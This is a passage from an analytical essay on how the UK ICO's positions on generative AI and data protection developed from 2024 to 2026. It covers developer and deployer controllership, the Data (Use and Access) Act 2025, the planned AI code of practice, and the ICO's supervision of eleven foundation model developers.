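| The developer collects data and trains the base model | The developer |
| The business sends customer data for fine-tuning | The business, with the developer most likely its processor |
| The developer fine-tunes the model with that data | The business alone if it has meaningful influence over the main decisions; otherwise both jointly |
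| The developer runs the adapted model for the business | The business alone or both jointly, on the same test |
| The developer uses what people type into the adapted model to train its base model further | The developer, as a separate controller, under an agreement with the business |

Technology companies and trade bodies said that developers have too little control at deployment to be more than processors. CIPL's *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) argues more carefully that deployers decide what to use a model for and whether to put personal data into it, and that the developer often knows nothing about those decisions. CIPL thought the two would often be separate controllers, one after the other, and that joint controllership should not be the starting assumption. A deployer's lack of information about the model is a transparency problem and does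 not mean that the companies share a purpose.

The ICO kept its position, saying that a developer's earlier decisions may still shape how the model handles data at deployment. It added that joint controllers do not share every duty equally but agree who does what, including who answers people's requests. A contract cannot, however, change who is actually in control. This partly answers an industry body's concern that the stronger company would shift its obligations to the weaker one, though the stronger company may still dictate how the work is divided.

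The ICO was firmest about client data. A developer that uses a deployer's data for its own purposes, such as improving its models, is a controller for that use, whoever else benefits. The ICO rejected some respondents' suggestion that the developer could remain a processor because the deployer would benefit too.

CIPL's argument is stronger on purposes, because a bank that wants to answer customers' questions and a developer that wants to sell a model may have few purposes in common. The ICO's argument is stronger on means. Suppose the bank's chatbot, built on a closed model, repeats the forum mother's posts to a customer. The bank has never seen the training data and cannot remove her posts from the model. On CIPL's view, she could still complain to the developer about the training, but the bank would be the controller for the leak and could do little except add a filter to prevent another.

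## What the report left to later guidance and legislation

When the ICO published the outcomes report, Parliament was still debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the ICO warned that the new law might affect its positions. It also lacked the evidence to settle several questions. It left five pieces of work for later:

- Updating its core guidance on AI, first published in 2020. The ICO promised to revise it after the bill passed, add generative AI and consult on the result. Respondents had asked for examples of a specific enough training purpose, of good ways to communicate a model's accuracy, and of who is the controller in common arrangements. The ICO agreed to consider the first two requests but only invited further discussion of the third.
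- Finding out whether developers really need scraped data, through further talks with developers, academics and non-governmental organisations.
- Establishing when a trained model contains personal data, which the ICO said needed more research.
- Deciding how the law applies to special category data in training sets. The ICO said it was scrutinising developers' practices, but gave no date for a conclusion.
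- Publishing a joint statement with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to many uses. It was to explain how data protection law interacts with competition and consumer law.

Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* lists two more grey areas: when companies in an AI supply chain are joint controllers, and how much a developer must tell people whose data it got from someone else. The ICO had given its view on both, but too generally to decide many real cases.

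### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The bill became law on 19 June 2025, according to GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reported that most of the bill's data protection changes were in force by late April 2026.

The Act does not give developers a lawful basis for training without a balancing test, which is the change that would have helped them most. Recognised legitimate interest removes the balancing test, but training AI is not among its approved purposes. A company building a fraud detection tool might argue that its work falls under preventing crime, which is an approved purpose. The developer that scraped the parenting forum for a general-purpose chatbot cannot argue this and still has to pass the three-part test.

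The Act's definition of scientific research might be more useful to some developers. It covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial research and technological development. Data protection law makes it easier to reuse personal data for research if the organisation has safeguards in place. A laboratory studying how language models learn could probably meet the definition. A company training a chatbot to sell would find this harder, because much of its work is ordinary product development. Even if it met the definition, it would still need a lawful basis for using the data.

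The Act also affects whether developers must tell people that they have scraped their data. In 2024 developers relied on the exemption for disproportionate effort. The Act now lists factors that help decide when that exemption applies, including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards around it. The forum developer could cite the first two, since it copied posts by a very large number of parents over 15 years. But an organisation that uses the exemption must still protect people's interests, including by making the information public, so a vague notice remains a problem.

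GDPRLocal describes the Act's new rules on automated decisions as more permissive, with added safeguards for individuals. These rules matter most to deployers, such as an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants.

### The code of practice and the core guidance

While the bill was before Parliament, the government committed to requiring the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. To do so, the government first has to make secondary legislation. A statutory code has more legal weight than the outcomes report because courts must take it into account where relevant.

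The code took longer than the Act might suggest. In January 2025 Edwards had promised ministers a single set of rules for AI. Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* reported in early 2026 that the ICO was working with the government to turn those rules into the code. In March, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the government was still developing the legislation and the ICO was doing preparatory work. GDPRLocal cited 2026 regulations that require the code and expected final guidance that summer. But in October DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

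The ICO plans to base parts of the code on separate guidance about automated decisions. In March it expected to consult on a draft within months, and Bevan Brittan reported in late April that AI-related guidance was out for consultation. On 29 May the ICO (2026) listed the code among its priorities for 2026/27, after two ministers had asked for a plan to support safe innovation with AI. In October it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which it also intends to use in developing the code. Responses were due by 20 November, so the code was unlikely to be finished before 2027.

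There was less sign of progress on the core guidance. In its March update the ICO promised new policy positions for developers that would build on the 2024 consultation, but gave no date for revising the guidance and did not mention the examples respondents had requested. Developers can learn something from the commitments the ICO later obtained from individual companies, but these are a poor substitute for examples in guidance because a company's privacy policy describes its own practice and does not show the legal minimum.

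The ICO is due to become the board-led Information Commission during 2026/27, so a different body may issue the finished code. According to the ICO's *A year in review*, all its functions transfer to the new body. The 2024 positions therefore did not lapse when Edwards left, though the board could revise them.

### The statement on competition

The promised joint statement with the CMA seems to have become the foundation models article by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of the ICO, the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. One section covers how competition, consumer and data protection law fit together, as the ICO had said the statement would. The law firm Freeths credited the article to the ICO and the CMA in *ICO and CMA publish article concerning safeguards to protect data privacy*. The link between the promised statement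 and the article is an inference from the article's subject and authorship.

The article is most useful on the relationship between developers and deployers. The DRCF says that deployers of both open and closed models need information about the model, its training data and its risks to make informed decisions about personal data and to check that they are complying with data protection and consumer law. This supports the ICO's view that a deployer's lack of information matters, but it does not settle whether the bank in the earlier example is a joint controller with the company that built its chatbot.

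The DRCF referred readers to a joint statement from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for the general relationship between the areas of law. That statement may still be sound, since the statutes have similar aims whatever the technology, but it was not written with the disputes of 2024 in mind. One of those disputes was whether large developers could push their legal duties onto smaller deployers, which concerns market power as much as data protection.

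### Eleven developers under supervision

The ICO applied its positions to individual companies without waiting for the code. In its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025, it committed to scrutinising foundation model developers. Mondaq noted that the strategy explicitly mentioned special category data in foundation models, a sign that the ICO might look closely at compliance with article 9.

As Stan reported, the ICO selected 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. It gathered evidence of how they complied with the law and asked for assurances about reducing harm. It also commissioned research into the types, scale and severity of harm that training and developing foundation models can cause. This research could help with the balancing test, where developers and civil society groups had disagreed about harm with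 little evidence on either side.

In January 2026, the ICO said in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* that its work had already led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of these changes improved transparency and security, while others stopped the processing of data until the company could meet its legal obligations. The ICO estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and would benefit. This figure does not measure how many people's data the changes protected, since people whose data is used, such as the former partners and teachers in the forum posts, may never have used a chatbot themselves.

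On 8 October 2026 the ICO published *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, its report on the programme. The ICO announced that 10 of the 11 companies had changed their practices or promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh was xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. The ICO had paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation.

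Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples of what companies agreed to. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data as it develops a model. This is close to what the ICO had asked for on purpose limitation in 2024. Non-users are also the right people to inform, since a parent whose old forum posts are in a training set may have no account with the developer. Apple promised to add details to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, the written record of the three-part test. It will describe its purposes for processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters.

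Both improve documentation, but neither limits what a developer may collect or gives people a way to remove their data from a model. The ten companies also committed to stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. These could matter more to individuals, depending on whether a request leads to deletion from the training set, a filter on outputs or only a clearer refusal.

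### How far the October report went beyond December 2024

Alongside the commitments, the ICO published its expectations of developers, which Jameson lists under five subjects: transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, personal data in models and special category data. The ICO had already taken firm positions on the first three in December 2024.

The ICO has become slightly stricter about safeguards. In 2024 it told developers to test and review them, but it now expects developers to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. A developer that relies on an output filter would therefore need to measure how often the filter fails, including when users try to get round it.

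The ICO made more progress on the two questions it had postponed. According to DIGIT, it set out positions on whether foundation models may contain personal data and on how developers can lawfully use special category data. On the first question, Poireault reported the ICO's concern about growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, including email signatures, passwords and the keys that give software access to other systems. An email signature usually identifies a living person, so such evidence makes it hard to maintain that models in general do not store personal data, although it does not show how much any particular model has memorised.

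Special category data remained difficult. Jameson's article describes UK and EU expectations as broadly aligned, but identifies the treatment of this data as one of their differences. A developer operating in both places cannot assume that the EDPB's proposed way around article 9 for incidental collection will satisfy the ICO.

The necessity of scraping was not one of the five subjects, though it comes under lawful basis as part of the three-part test. Coverage of the October report did not indicate that the ICO had decided how good a licensed alternative must be before scraping becomes unnecessary. The ICO should have been much better able to judge this after two years of supervision, because it could ask 11 large developers what they had tried.

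In October, the ICO acknowledged that "current foundation model training practices present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law and the duty of data protection by design. It said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government, and that industry, regulators and ministers would need to work together to solve the problem.

In 2024 the ICO put the burden of compliance almost entirely on developers, and it has not withdrawn that position or called for an exemption. But it has since taken a compliance problem to ministers, which at least allows for the possibility that the law will change instead of the technology. Developers could reasonably see this as encouragement, and civil society groups have reason to worry about what the government will do.

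Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO accepts there is still no settled way to remove someone's details from a model already trained on them. The mother who asked the chatbot's developer to erase her posts might now get a clearer explanation and an easier form, but if the model has memorised the posts, the developer may be no better able to remove them than in 2024.

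### Commitments or formal enforcement

Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, defended the programme by saying that engagement had "secured real commitments" that would help people understand and control how companies use their data. The ICO promised to monitor whether the companies keep those commitments and to keep working with those that engage constructively. It also expects privacy technology to improve, so it can ask for more as better tools become available.

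Speed is a good argument for this approach. The ICO set up the programme in 2025 and had changes or promises from ten companies by October 2026, whereas its 2022 fine against Clearview AI was still in the courts four years later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also uses supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of the regulator's work and has sections on the benefits of supervision and on what happens when the regulator finds that a company is not complying.

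The case for enforcement rests on what civil society groups demanded in 2024, which was that developers retrain unlawful models. A company that only promises a better privacy policy doesn't meet that demand. It keeps the model in the meantime, and whether the original training was lawful remains unresolved. In a formal decision, the ICO would have to address that question, and the company could appeal, which would allow a court to rule on the ICO's interpretation of the law. Supervision may never lead to such a ruling, even if many companies cooperate.

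The ICO warned that it would intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards". Its investigations into X and xAI show that it is willing to act, but they may not settle the questions about training. According to Poireault, they concern the use of personal data in relation to Grok and the system's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and video. The ICO could decide both issues without ruling on whether xAI needed to scrape the web.

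Supervision probably works best for problems that are cheap to fix, such as vague notices and thin assessments. A company has much less reason to make expensive changes voluntarily, such as retraining a model or giving up a useful source of data, unless it believes the ICO would otherwise order them. The ICO's acknowledgement in October weakens that threat somewhat. A developer facing a penalty for failing to remove data from a model could reply that the ICO itself had described compliance as technically difficult and asked the government to help.
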